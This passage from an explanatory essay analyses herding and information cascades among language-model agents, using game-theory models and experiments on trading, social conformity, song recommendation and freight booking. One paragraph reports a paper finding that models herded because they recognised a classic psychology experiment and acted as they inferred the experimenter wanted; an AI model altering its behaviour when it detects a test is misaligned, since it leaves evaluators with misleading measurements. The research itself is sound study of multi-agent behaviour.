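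A strong model that recognizes Morris and Shin's game could solve the equations from memory, so at least one version of the task should be worded as an ordinary purchase of copper, without game-theory terms. If the agents play repeated rounds, the experimenter should draw a new, unrelated state each round. The agents would then have no trend in the state to extrapolate, so if their weight on private signals moved toward equilibrium, that would suggest they were learning how others use the summary.

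## Acting in sequence: when agents copy those who went before

So far the copper buyers have bid at the same time. Suppose instead that they decide one after another whether to buy now or wait, and each sees what earlier buyers did but not the data behind their decisions. Buying now is right if copper is about to become scarce. In this setting, a buyer can have good reason to ignore its own data even if it has no wish to match anyone.

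### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this situation in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a range of options and some have no private signal. The other model is simpler. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a line of people who each adopt or reject something. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person gains only by choosing correctly and has an independent private signal with the same chance of being right, say 70%.

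Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob sees her choice and can work out her signal. If his own signal agrees, he does the same as Ann. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's signal was good and that Bob's probably was too. Together these outweigh a single bad signal, so Carol adopts even if her own signal is bad. Dan therefore learns nothing about her signal from her choice. He is in the same position as Carol was, so he adopts as well, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol decides as if she were first.

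A cascade starts once adopters outnumber rejecters by two, or the reverse, however many people have already chosen. If each signal is right 70% of the time, Ann and Bob both choose correctly with a probability of 0.595 and both choose wrongly with a probability of 0.195. If they choose differently, the process starts again with the next person. About a quarter of cascades are therefore wrong, and people far down the line are right only 75% of the time, little better than the 70% they would manage alone. Forty people who pooled their signals would be right more than 99% of the time.

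Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that such cascades are fragile. The evidence behind them stops growing after the first few choices, so a small amount of new public information can reverse them. But cascades are fragile only if people realize that the later choices carry no information. A copper buyer that counted thirty copied purchases as thirty separate pieces of evidence would need much more new information to change its decision.

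The model also depends on choices being coarse. Later buyers can infer little of a buyer's data from a decision to buy or wait, but they would keep learning from exact bids like those in the earlier game.

### Agents that favor their own signal

An agent might give its own signal more weight than it gives an earlier choice. Call these the private weight and the public weight, and suppose that all signals are equally accurate. The agent abandons its own signal when

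lead × public weight > private weight

An agent gives up its own signal when its predecessors' lead for the other option exceeds the ratio of the private weight to the public weight. Because the lead is a whole number, a small change in the ratio often makes no difference. In Wang and Liu's experiment, the models typically weighted individual news about 1.2 times as heavily as aggregate news, and the highest ratio was about 1.65. Those weights may not carry over to other agents' choices. If they did, an agent with either ratio would stick to its own signal against one predecessor but give it up against two that agreed, so a modest tilt toward private signals would not prevent cascades.

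It makes them less likely to be wrong. When Bob's signal conflicts with Ann's choice, he now follows his signal instead of tossing a coin, so Carol can infer exactly what he saw from his choice. The table shows what happens in a long line of agents that all use the same ratio.

| Private weight ÷ public weight | Lead that starts a cascade | Average number of agents that use their own signals first (70% signals) | Wrong cascades, 70% signals | Wrong cascades, 55% signals |
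|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 30% | 45% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 16% | 40% |
| Between 2 and 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 7% | 35% |
| Between 3 and 4 | 4 | 9.3 | 3% | 31% |

A ratio above two hurts the agent that has it. With 70% signals, an agent that follows its own signal against a lead of two is wrong 70% of the time. But its choice gives useful information to the agents that act after it, a benefit that a self-interested agent ignores.

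The rule leaves out the payoffs from matching, which Bikhchandani and colleagues note can strengthen or weaken the tendency to copy. Buyers that wanted to bid alike would start copying sooner, while buyers that gained by being different would follow their own signals for longer.

### Language models in a trading experiment

The best-known evidence that language models resist copying comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025). They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in a random order, and each can buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time and sees all earlier trades. Before each trade, the traders state what they would do with a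 good signal and with a bad one, so the experimenters can see directly whether the signal affects their decisions.

Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all the traders in its own sessions.

The price makes this game different from the one that Ann, Bob and Carol play. It starts at 50, and a computer adjusts it after each trade. In one version, the computer sets the price as if every trader has a signal. After two purchases it raises the price to 84.5, the asset's average value after two good signals. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at only 70, so they should sell. Traders never profit from copying earlier traders, because the price already reflects what those traders knew.

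In another version, the computer sets the price as if there were only a 15% chance of any news, so the price moves slowly. The traders know that there is news and that earlier trades very probably reflect it. After a run of purchases, even a trader with a bad signal may expect the asset to be worth more than its price, and so expect to profit by copying the earlier buyers. Hansen and Lee also ran a version with the price fixed at 50, which is essentially the classic cascade game.

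| Share of decisions | Full price adjustment: models | Full price adjustment: professionals | Slow adjustment: models | Slow adjustment: professionals | Fixed price: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 61.0% | 45.7% | 97.4% | 50.9% | 99.7% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 9.4% | 19.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Declined to trade whatever the signal | 0.1% | 12.3% | 0% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

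Most of the remaining decisions followed one signal and declined to trade on the other. The models herd less than professionals, as Hansen and Lee conclude, but the professionals rarely herded either. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revision under the same title, estimate that professionals followed the majority regardless of their signals in about 5% of decisions with full price adjustment and 6% with slow adjustment. The professionals refused to trade far more often than they herded.

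The models also differed widely from one another. With full price adjustment, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in fewer than 40%. When models made the same trade regardless of their signal, they always traded against the majority.

### Why the models traded against the crowd

The models' written explanations suggest that this happened because they often ignored the evidence in earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one, based only on the signal's accuracy, and compared that value with the price. In one session, one purchase and four sales had brought the price down to 15.52. Two of the agents would have bought even after a bad signal, because 30 is more than 15.52. They overlooked that the sales were evidence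 that the asset was worthless.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its decision, as Hansen and Lee acknowledge in the revision, but here the explanations fit the trades. They also change the meaning of the most impressive figure, the 97% of decisions that followed private signals when the price adjusted slowly. The price stayed close to 50 in that version, so a trader that always values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one will buy in the first case and sell in the second, however strong the evidence from earlier trades. Such a trader follows its own signal because it ignores the other traders, so the 97% figure shows little about how much weight the model would give them if it took them into account.

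This can be an expensive mistake. At one point in the slow version, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it would sell after a bad signal, expecting to gain about 32. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad signal, so selling would have lost about 21. The models never copied earlier traders, though doing so would have paid in 37% of their decisions in the slow version and 38% with a fixed price.

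The results barely changed when Hansen and Lee told models to act as professional traders who maximize their firm's profits, or as rational agents who use all available information. It also mattered little whether the game's currency was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit. Telling the models outright when copying was the best choice did change their behavior. In the slow version they then copied in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. They still missed many opportunities, since copying would have been profitable in 82% of decisions. Such opportunities were probably more common than before because each copied trade lengthens the run that the next trader sees.

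Copying can help an individual trader but harm the market. In the 2026 revision, Hansen and Lee simulated 100 trades in a row with the slow price. When traders behaved like the unguided models, prices converged on the true value. When they behaved like the guided ones, the median error shrank faster, but the average error never reached zero because a few runs of copying had started from wrong signals. After 100 trades, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of the simulated markets, but in the worst one it was off by 99.99.

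An operator could also correct the models' mistake with software. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, describe an agent in which a language model reads the text and a separate program updates the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses its action. They prove that a sequence of such agents ends up in a cascade, even if the agents share a limited number of their private observations. Making agents learn from their predecessors therefore brings back the problem that Hansen and Lee's models avoided.

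### Nine models and three professions

Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured the private and public weights directly in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* and got quite different results. They gave nine models a single private clue and the decisions of one to three equally well-informed colleagues, whom the prompt labeled as humans or AIs. The models had to choose between two diagnoses, two legal verdicts or two types of investment. The prompt stated how accurate the clue and each colleague were, and asked for step-by-step reasoning, a decision and a confidence level.

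A weight of one means a model used a piece of evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The models gave human and AI colleagues almost identical weights, so the table combines them.

| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Private weight | Weight on each colleague | Ratio | Chose own signal when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 54% |
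| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.52 | 40% |

In the investment task, the ratio is about the same as for Wang and Liu's two kinds of news, and two predecessors who made the same choice would be enough to start a cascade. In the legal task, one predecessor is enough. If Ann votes to convict, Bob gives her vote a weight of 1.55 and his own contrary clue only 0.81, so he convicts as well. Carol then sees two votes for conviction and has even less reason to trust her own clue. Everyone repeats Ann's verdict, which is wrong 45% of the time. If forty such agents pooled their clues, they would be right nearly three quarters of the time.

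The models' choices were less extreme than the weights imply. When the evidence was balanced in the legal task, they still followed their own signal 40% of the time. If that figure also holds for a single predecessor who disagrees, Bob's vote for conviction reveals only about a quarter as much about his clue as an independent vote would, so Carol would be wrong to give it the same weight as Ann's. Zhong et al. did not test whether models make this mistake, because the colleagues' decisions in the prompts were scripted and no model acted after another.

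The medical weights are the least reliable. They imply that a model whose signal agrees with two colleagues should be about 79% confident, but the models reported 86% on average. For the other two tasks, the same calculation is within a percentage point of the reported confidence. The models also chose their own signal slightly more than half the time in balanced medical cases, even though its estimated weight is lower than a colleague's.

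Zhong and colleagues think that high uncertainty makes models rely on the crowd in a way that resembles social pressure among people. However, every legal case had 55% signals and every investment case had 70% signals, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of accuracy and topic. The medical and investment signals were almost equally accurate, yet the ratio fell from 1.20 to 0.86. If the medical weights are even roughly right, the topic or the wording probably matters too.

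The legal result can also be explained without social pressure, because the models may have failed to discount unreliable colleagues enough. Measured in log-odds, a 55% signal carries about a quarter as much evidence as a 70% signal. Between the investment and legal tasks, the models' response to their own clue fell to about a quarter, but their response to each colleague only halved. The students in Cornand and Baeriswyl's laboratory made a similar mistake when they gave inaccurate public signals too much weight.

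An experimenter could test which explanation is right by running all three topics at each level of accuracy. If the ratio varied with accuracy whatever the topic, the copper buyers would be most likely to copy one another when their own data were poor. Early mistakes would then be common, and few buyers would act on the data that could correct them.

### Signals that contradict what an agent already believes

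The weight an agent gives its signal may also depend on whether the signal agrees with what the agent already thinks. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), language models decided whether to buy a new car after seeing earlier buyers' decisions and a private message of known accuracy. The models reacted too little to messages that supported their existing belief and too strongly to messages that contradicted it. Arghal and colleagues note that other researchers have found both biases in people.

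Only the overreaction affects whether a cascade starts. An agent that already leans toward buying will buy after a favorable message, however weakly it responds. A cascade doesn't start if the agent refuses to buy after an unfavorable message. Accordingly, Arghal and colleagues find that language models need a stronger shared belief than Bayesian agents do before they ignore their private signals.

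The overreaction would have to be large to make much difference to the cascade. With 70% signals, two purchases that each reveal a good signal raise the shared belief to 84%. An agent with a bad signal would then decline to buy only if it treated that signal as more than 84% accurate, which means giving it over twice its proper weight.

### What changes the weights

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in both Hansen and Lee's experiment and Zhong et al.'s. In Hansen and Lee's fixed-price game, it followed its own signal, which was 70% accurate, in more than 99% of decisions, although copying would have been profitable in half of them. In Zhong et al.'s investment task, where signals were also 70% accurate, the nine models together gave each colleague nearly as much weight as their own clue. But Zhong et al. told the models how accurate each colleague was, while Hansen and Lee's traders saw only a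 list of purchases and sales and had to work out for themselves that a purchase suggested a good signal. Models may therefore copy much more readily when the prompt presents earlier choices as evidence.

Herding also depends on how agents see earlier choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reexamined an experiment that told models how many others had chosen each answer. When the models instead had to pick up the others' opinions from a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and in some setups disappeared. The paper attributes this to leading models recognizing the explicit count as a classic psychology experiment and behaving as they infer the experimenter wants. However, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that newer models still follow visible popularity counts.

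Agents may copy their predecessors more when they see the reasons for earlier decisions as well as the decisions. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports on models that judged applications in sequence, each reading what earlier ones had concluded. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. The paper suggests that larger models write more authoritative explanations, which later agents are less likely to reject. But the agents were judging the same application, so some might have made the same error without reading the earlier conclusions.

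Even the labels on signals can change behavior. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards and Llama 3 began to follow the crowd in some rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before.

A single pair of weights may also be too simple. The weighted rule treats three adopters against one the same as 33 against 31, because both are leads of two. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. No single response curve described their decisions. Predictions based only on the fraction of those accounts that had shared the post were often wrong, because the number of accounts mattered too. An operator would therefore have to measure how often its agents copy in the setting where it plans to use them.

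It would also have to repeat the measurement on current models, because the ones tested by Hansen and Lee and by Zhong and colleagues are all now well behind the best. Hansen and Lee's four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The nine that Zhong and colleagues tested, which include GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are from late 2024 and the first half of 2025.

Newer models seem better at the step that Hansen and Lee's traders missed. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, three traders each hold part of the information needed to value an asset and must infer the rest from one another's trades. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right price more often than older models in the three easier versions of the game, but not in the hardest, which takes more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Carol needs only a short chain of reasoning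 to learn from Ann and Bob. A model that can follow it will make fewer costly mistakes than Hansen and Lee's traders did, but will also have good reason to join a cascade.

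## Feeds built from the agents' own choices

So far the copper buyers' market summary has come from an outside source, and its errors have been unrelated to their bids. But many real feeds record what their own readers have done. Order flow, customer ratings and download counts are examples, and a market summary that reported yesterday's average bid would be another.

Such a feed creates a loop, because buyers read the summary before they bid and their bids go into the next one. If the first summary is too high, the buyers bid too high, and the next summary seems to confirm the first. But their bids also reflect their private signals, so the feed can pass some of that information on to everyone. When buyers give more weight to their private signals, early errors fade sooner and the feed becomes more informative.

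### How long an early error lasts

Suppose the right price is 100, the first summary says 104, and the buyers' private readings average 100. Each buyer bids the average of its own reading and the latest summary, so the first day's bids average 102. If each later summary reports the previous day's average bid, the second day's bids average 101. The error halves every day and is below 0.01 after nine days.

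Suppose the summary reports the average of every figure so far, with the original 104 counting as one day's figure. The average falls to 103 after one day and 102.5 after two, but it is still 101.4 after nine, because old bids that contain the original error stay in it. With a private weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, it would be 102.0 after nine days. Download counts and star ratings also accumulate past choices, so an early accident lasts longer in them than in a record of the latest choices.

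These buyers treat each summary as fresh evidence, although it partly repeats earlier summaries. People do something similar. In the experiment in *Individual vs. Social Learning*, pairs of subjects repeatedly saw each other's past actions and their own private signals. They treated their partner's actions as if their own earlier actions had not influenced the partner. The median subject extracted only 1.6% of the information available in the partner's actions, compared with about 20% when the partner could not see the subject's actions.

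### A two-round example

A more careful reader can remove the repetition. Suppose the first-round buyers again see a summary of 104, give it half the weight, and bid 102 on average. The feed shows this average as 102.5 because some trades are missing. A second-round buyer that knows the weights subtracts half of 104, which leaves 50.5, and doubles the result to get 101, an estimate of the average private reading in the first round.

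If the first-round buyers had used a private weight of 1/3, they would have bid 102.67 on average, and the feed would have reported 103.17. Subtracting two thirds of 104 from that and multiplying by three gives 101.5. The same reporting error of 0.5 distorts the estimate by 1.5 instead of 1, because the bids contained less private information.

*Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) gives the general rule that, in a large population with independent private errors, the feed gains precision equal to κ² times the reporting precision. The table uses the baseline signals, with α = β = 1, and a reporting precision of 4. The second-round buyers have fresh private signals of precision 1 and make the best estimate they can.

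| First-round private weight κ | First-round squared error | Precision the feed gains | Second-round squared error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equilibrium with r = 0.5) | 0.556 | 0.44 | 0.409 | 0.965 |
| 1/2 (Bayesian weight) | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 1.21 | 0.312 | 0.817 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 1.44 | 0.291 | 0.811 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 4.00 | 0.167 | 1.167 |

The total is lowest when κ is about 0.60. A κ of 0.50 would make first-round buyers slightly more accurate, but later readers gain more from the extra private information than the first buyers lose. The weight of 0.55, used earlier to illustrate Wang and Liu's results, is therefore better than the Bayesian weight for the two rounds together. The equilibrium weight of agents who want to match one another is considerably worse.

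A self-interested buyer has no reason to make this sacrifice. Vives (1997), in *Learning from Others*, finds that agents in such a market give their private information less weight than would be best for everyone over time. Vives calls this herding, although no one has to copy anyone else's choice. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) attributes limits on a group's learning speed to the same trade-off between choosing the best action and using actions to inform others.

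### Why the feed improves slowly

The feed keeps improving as new buyers with fresh private data bid, but more slowly each round. As it becomes more precise, buyers rightly rely on it more, so their bids add less private information to it. If the buyers in the example use Bayesian weights, the feed's precision rises by 1.00 after the first round, then by 0.44, 0.34 and 0.28.

In the long run, precision grows only with the cube root of the number of rounds. By Vives's estimate, a gain that would take ten more rounds if the feed recorded actions perfectly takes about 1,000 with reporting noise. But learning continues, unlike in an information cascade, because buyers can adjust their bids by small amounts.

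A good first summary can make later readers worse off. Without the 104, the first buyers would have bid their own readings, and the feed would have entered the second round with a precision of 4 instead of 2. The first buyers' expected squared error would have doubled, but every later round would have been more accurate. By the eighth round, the cumulative error would have been lower. Vives shows that public information can cause this kind of harm even when nobody wants to match anyone else.

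This harm occurs only if many buyers act before the feed updates. If the feed in this example updated continuously, one that started out more precise would stay more precise. *Learning from private and public observations of othersʼ actions* (Amador and Weill, 2012) also finds that an initial release of public information always helps if agents learn only from a public source such as prices. If they also learn through private channels, such as local contacts, more initial public information leaves them knowing less in the long run.

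An operator could keep private information entering the feed by hiding the feed from some buyers. Vives shows that learning stays fast if some agents in every round know the state perfectly, because those agents ignore the feed. Buyers that cannot see the feed would have a similar effect, although their own bids would be less accurate.

The advice to use more private information may not hold when the feed is a price that the agents pay, because each buyer's trades change the price for everyone else. *Endogenous Public Information and Welfare in Market Games* (Vives, 2017) finds that this effect leads traders to put too much weight on private information, and that in the standard case this effect outweighs the benefit to learning. But an earlier version of the paper finds that agents who gain by acting alike always put too little weight on private information.

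### Rerunning the Music Lab with language models

All these results assume that readers know how their predecessors used the feed. The best evidence on what language models do with a feed of past choices comes from a new version of the Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. In the original, they put people in separate online markets that offered the same 48 songs by unknown bands. In some markets, participants could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Seeing these counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable.

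In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues reported a version with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. The agents saw only the titles and lyrics of 48 new computer-generated songs. Each agent had an age, gender, country and favorite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent acted.

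Each model had 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, and those agents could see the counts. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight ranked them by count. All counts started at zero, so any differences in popularity came from the agents' own choices.

Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far songs' shares of recommendations moved from their shares in the world without counts. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and rises as they move apart. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only counts, and about four times when they also saw a ranking.

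The ratio fell because ranking affected people more than it affected the models. Ranking increased the models' average divergence by 65%, which implies that human divergence rose nearly fourfold. People tend to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, but most of the models showed little sign of this. The comparison without ranking is therefore better evidence of how strongly each group responds to popularity itself.

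### Early choices and later correction

With ranking, a song's share differed between two worlds of the same model by an average of 2.4 percentage points across all songs and models, which is more than the average song's share of 2.1%. When agents could not see counts, the difference between two random groups of the same size was 0.3 points.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well a song's popularity could be predicted from its appeal in the world without counts and from its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table gives the correlations. The columns for appeal cover all recommendations in a world, while those for the first 30 agents cover only later recommendations.

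| Population | Appeal, counts only | First 30 agents, counts only | Appeal, with ranking | First 30 agents, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the ranked worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely determined later popularity, while the songs' appeal hardly mattered. For GPT-5, later popularity correlated strongly with both the early choices and the songs' appeal, so its early agents mostly chose songs that would have done well anyway.

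People corrected many of their early accidents. In 15 of 16 human worlds, downloads followed the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the models, this correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and with ranking the average change was close to zero. The models might still correct early accidents over longer runs, and those that followed appeal closely from the start had less to correct.

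Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, diverged less from their independent choices. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far when they saw only counts, and 3.2 times as far when they also saw a ranking. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less. The correlation was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 without it, though the −0.55 correlation just missed statistical significance. Most of the reasoning models also had high capability scores, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may well be less affected on this task.

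Part of the effect arises because agents could read the lyrics of only four songs. They could recommend a song only if they had chosen to read its lyrics, so an unpopular song could remain unread. When they could read 12, divergence under ranking fell by more than a third and unpredictability by about a sixth. Agents that pick a few search results to read face the same kind of limit. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random did not help.

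The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. The human experiment used different songs, and its participants downloaded songs instead of recommending them and chose how many to try. When songs were not ranked, people saw a grid and the models saw a list. An agent that has to recommend songs to others may also reasonably treat earlier recommendations as evidence of what others like. Hashemi and colleagues call for a human experiment with exactly the same task before anyone attributes the differences to the models.

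### Why song choices give no private weight

κ can't be calculated here by treating an agent's reaction to the lyrics as its private signal and the count as the public one, because the reaction is not a noisy reading of some true number. The prompts included no correct answer, no stated precision and no reward for accuracy or agreement. Even "intrinsic appeal" is only how often copies of the same model recommended the song without seeing counts.

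The counts changed the models' choices, but the experiment cannot show whether the models relied on them too much. An agent choosing which lyrics to read has seen only titles, while some earlier agents have read the songs, so following the count may be sensible. By contrast, a copper buyer that gives up its own accurate data to follow average bids makes a measurable mistake, because its bid can be compared with the right price.

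Researchers could measure both the private weight and how long early errors last by adding a feed of past bids to the copper-game test proposed earlier. They would also have to tell agents how earlier buyers had used their signals.

### When an AI summary learns from its own readers

A language model might also write the feed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and then influences them. Each person starts with one private signal and receives no further outside information. In every round, people average the beliefs of those they listen to with the AI system's output, and the system updates on the new beliefs.

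Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. The *learning gap* is the distance between this belief and the average of all the original signals. It can exist without AI, because people in a large group who mostly listen to one another hear the same information repeatedly. An AI system trained on their beliefs may narrow or widen this gap.

Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and links within a group are four times as likely as links between groups. Without AI, the majority's original signals get 75% of the weight in the final belief, instead of the 67% that would match the group's size. Now suppose everyone gives the AI's output half the weight, and its training data represents the groups in proportion to their size. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the majority's weight falls to 70% if the system replaces nine tenths of its output each round, and to 67.5% if it replaces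 one tenth. The slower system comes closer to 67% because it retains more of what it learned from the original signals, before people started repeating one another.

If the majority supplies 90% of the training weight, its final weight rises to 84% with fast updating and 88% with slow updating. Slow updating therefore also preserves mistakes in the training data. If people in both groups rely on the AI equally, the learning gap always widens when the majority's training weight is above a threshold, which is 80% in this example.

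When people rely only a little on the AI, giving the minority extra weight narrows the gap if the groups are moderately separated. It overcorrects if they are well mixed and makes learning worse if they are very separate.

The paper's main result applies when designers don't know how separate the groups are or how much each group relies on the AI. Below some updating speed, a range of training weights improves learning in every situation the designers consider, but above it practically none do. Fast updating isn't always harmful, though, since it narrowed the gap in the example with proportional training data.

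Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two local systems, each trained only on the group with first-hand information about its topic. These always improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the model assumes designers know which group is informed, and that this group relies on its own system more than the other group does. A copper feed would come close to this arrangement if it took its mine output figures only from mining firms and those firms were the best informed.

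### A freight market that responds to crowding

A song in the Music Lab doesn't become harder to recommend when others recommend it, but a popular freight carrier runs out of trucks and can raise its price. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market with 50 language-model agents that each had to ship one load a day for 30 days. The agents chose among 20 carriers, mostly using GPT-5.4 mini. Customer ratings changed as carriers completed deliveries.

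On the first day, the agents could not see one another's choices, but they had similar preferences and the same information. The three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices that day. In the main runs, this share then fell to 42%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. In one run, the first day's favorite fell from 74% of first choices to about 12% as its price reached the maximum.

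Crowding also brought business to new carriers, because agents that could not book a popular carrier tried ones with few or no ratings. The new carriers' ratings then moved toward their true quality. The strongest new carrier had a true reliability of 0.90, and its rating rose from 0.25, based on four reviews, to 0.84 after 81 loads. But the average price also rose, from 0.53 to 0.96, and the shippers' average gain halved.

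Ezaki and colleagues then changed what the agents could see. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day reduced the top three carriers' share to 29%, from 46% in a larger set of ordinary runs. The shippers' average gain rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Neither displaying a popularity score nor fixing the order of the list had a clear effect.

Remaining capacity and popularity both come from other agents' choices. A buyer may choose a carrier with a high popularity score because it seems good, but avoid one with little remaining capacity because it may have no room for the next load. The capacity figure also changed during the day, so agents could avoid a crowded carrier before it rejected them.

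Replacing ratings with carriers' true reliability had no detectable effect on concentration. But in this simulation reliability affected only reviews, not deliveries or payments, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it. More accurate ratings might matter more where unreliable carriers lose or delay goods.

Longer lists increased concentration for some models. With up to 10 carriers on each agent's list, the top three received 26–31% of GPT's first choices, compared with 43% when all 20 were visible. Much of this increase occurred because agents' short lists often left out the favorite. When the favorite did appear, GPT chose it less often from long lists than from short ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the top three's share stayed at 25–31% at every list length.

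The simulation provides less evidence than the Music Lab about how much early accidents affect the outcome. Concentration varied widely between runs, but about three quarters of that variation came from differences between the simulated markets, such as which carriers were cheap or reliable. Ezaki and colleagues did not rerun the same market from the same starting conditions, so they could not tell how often chance alone would have produced a different winner. All the agents also used the same prompt template, which probably made the first day's crowding worse than it would be among separately designed buyers.

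## Private signals that share the same errors

We have assumed so far that private errors are independent, which means they cancel out when many bids are averaged. But if all forty copper buyers run on one language model and misread their different order books in the same way, averaging their bids will not correct the mistake.

### Adding a shared error

Morris and Shin raised this problem themselves. They wrote that private signals would more realistically have "shared raw ingredients", and suggested a signal with two errors:

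private signal = state + shared error + individual error

Each agent's private error has a shared part, which is the same for every agent, and an individual part, which is independent across agents. The *error correlation*, ρ, is the fraction of the private error's variance that comes from the shared part, and also the correlation between any two agents' private errors. When ρ = 0 the model is the original one, and when ρ = 1 every agent has the same private reading.

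Suppose a very large population uses a private weight of κ. The average action then misses the state by κ times the shared error plus 1 − κ times the public signal's error. If those two errors are unrelated, the expected square of the miss is

common error = κ²ρ/β + (1 − κ)²/α

The table uses the baseline signals, with α = β = 1. It compares the equilibrium weight for independent errors with the weight of 0.55 used to illustrate Wang and Liu's results.

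| Error correlation ρ | Common error, κ = 1/3 | Common error, κ = 0.55 | κ that minimizes common error | Lowest common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raising the weight on private signals from 1/3 to 0.55 cuts the common error by more than half if the signals' errors are independent, by 29% if their correlation is ρ = 0.5, and by 9% if ρ = 1. Relying more on private signals therefore protects a group less as the errors in those signals become more correlated.

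Even a small correlation between errors matters in a large group. If the errors in any two private readings have correlation ρ, the average of n readings is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With forty buyers, the average is as precise as one from about eight independent buyers when ρ = 0.1, and about two when ρ = 0.5. Adding more buyers never raises this equivalent number above 1/ρ.

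The feed may even keep the buyers close to the truth. Suppose the right price is 100 and the market summary reports it correctly, but the buyers misread their own data and get 94 on average. With a private weight of 1/3 their bids average 98, and with a weight of 0.55 they average 96.7. If the same model also wrote the summary and made the same mistake there, both sources would give 94 and no choice of weights would help.

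### Who bears the cost

A shared error leaves each buyer as accurate as before. For a given κ, a buyer's expected squared error is κ²/β + (1 − κ)²/α, whatever ρ is. The shared error only turns some of the dispersion into common error. With κ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.5, dispersion falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and common error rises by the same amount. An operator that tested buyers one at a time would not detect the shared error, and the group would look better coordinated.

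If employers lose money when their bids differ from the average, they gain when all the buyers misread their data in the same way. The metals exchange loses, because it needs an accurate average bid. An employer that wants to match its rivals also has a reason to choose the model they use, because its mistakes will then resemble theirs. Payoffs that reward matching could therefore push a whole market toward one model.

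Buyers that know they share an error should also use different weights. A buyer's own reading now helps it predict the others' readings, so the summary loses some of its advantage as a guide to their bids. Matching coefficients as before gives an equilibrium weight of

κ = β(1 − r) / (α(1 − rρ) + β(1 − r))

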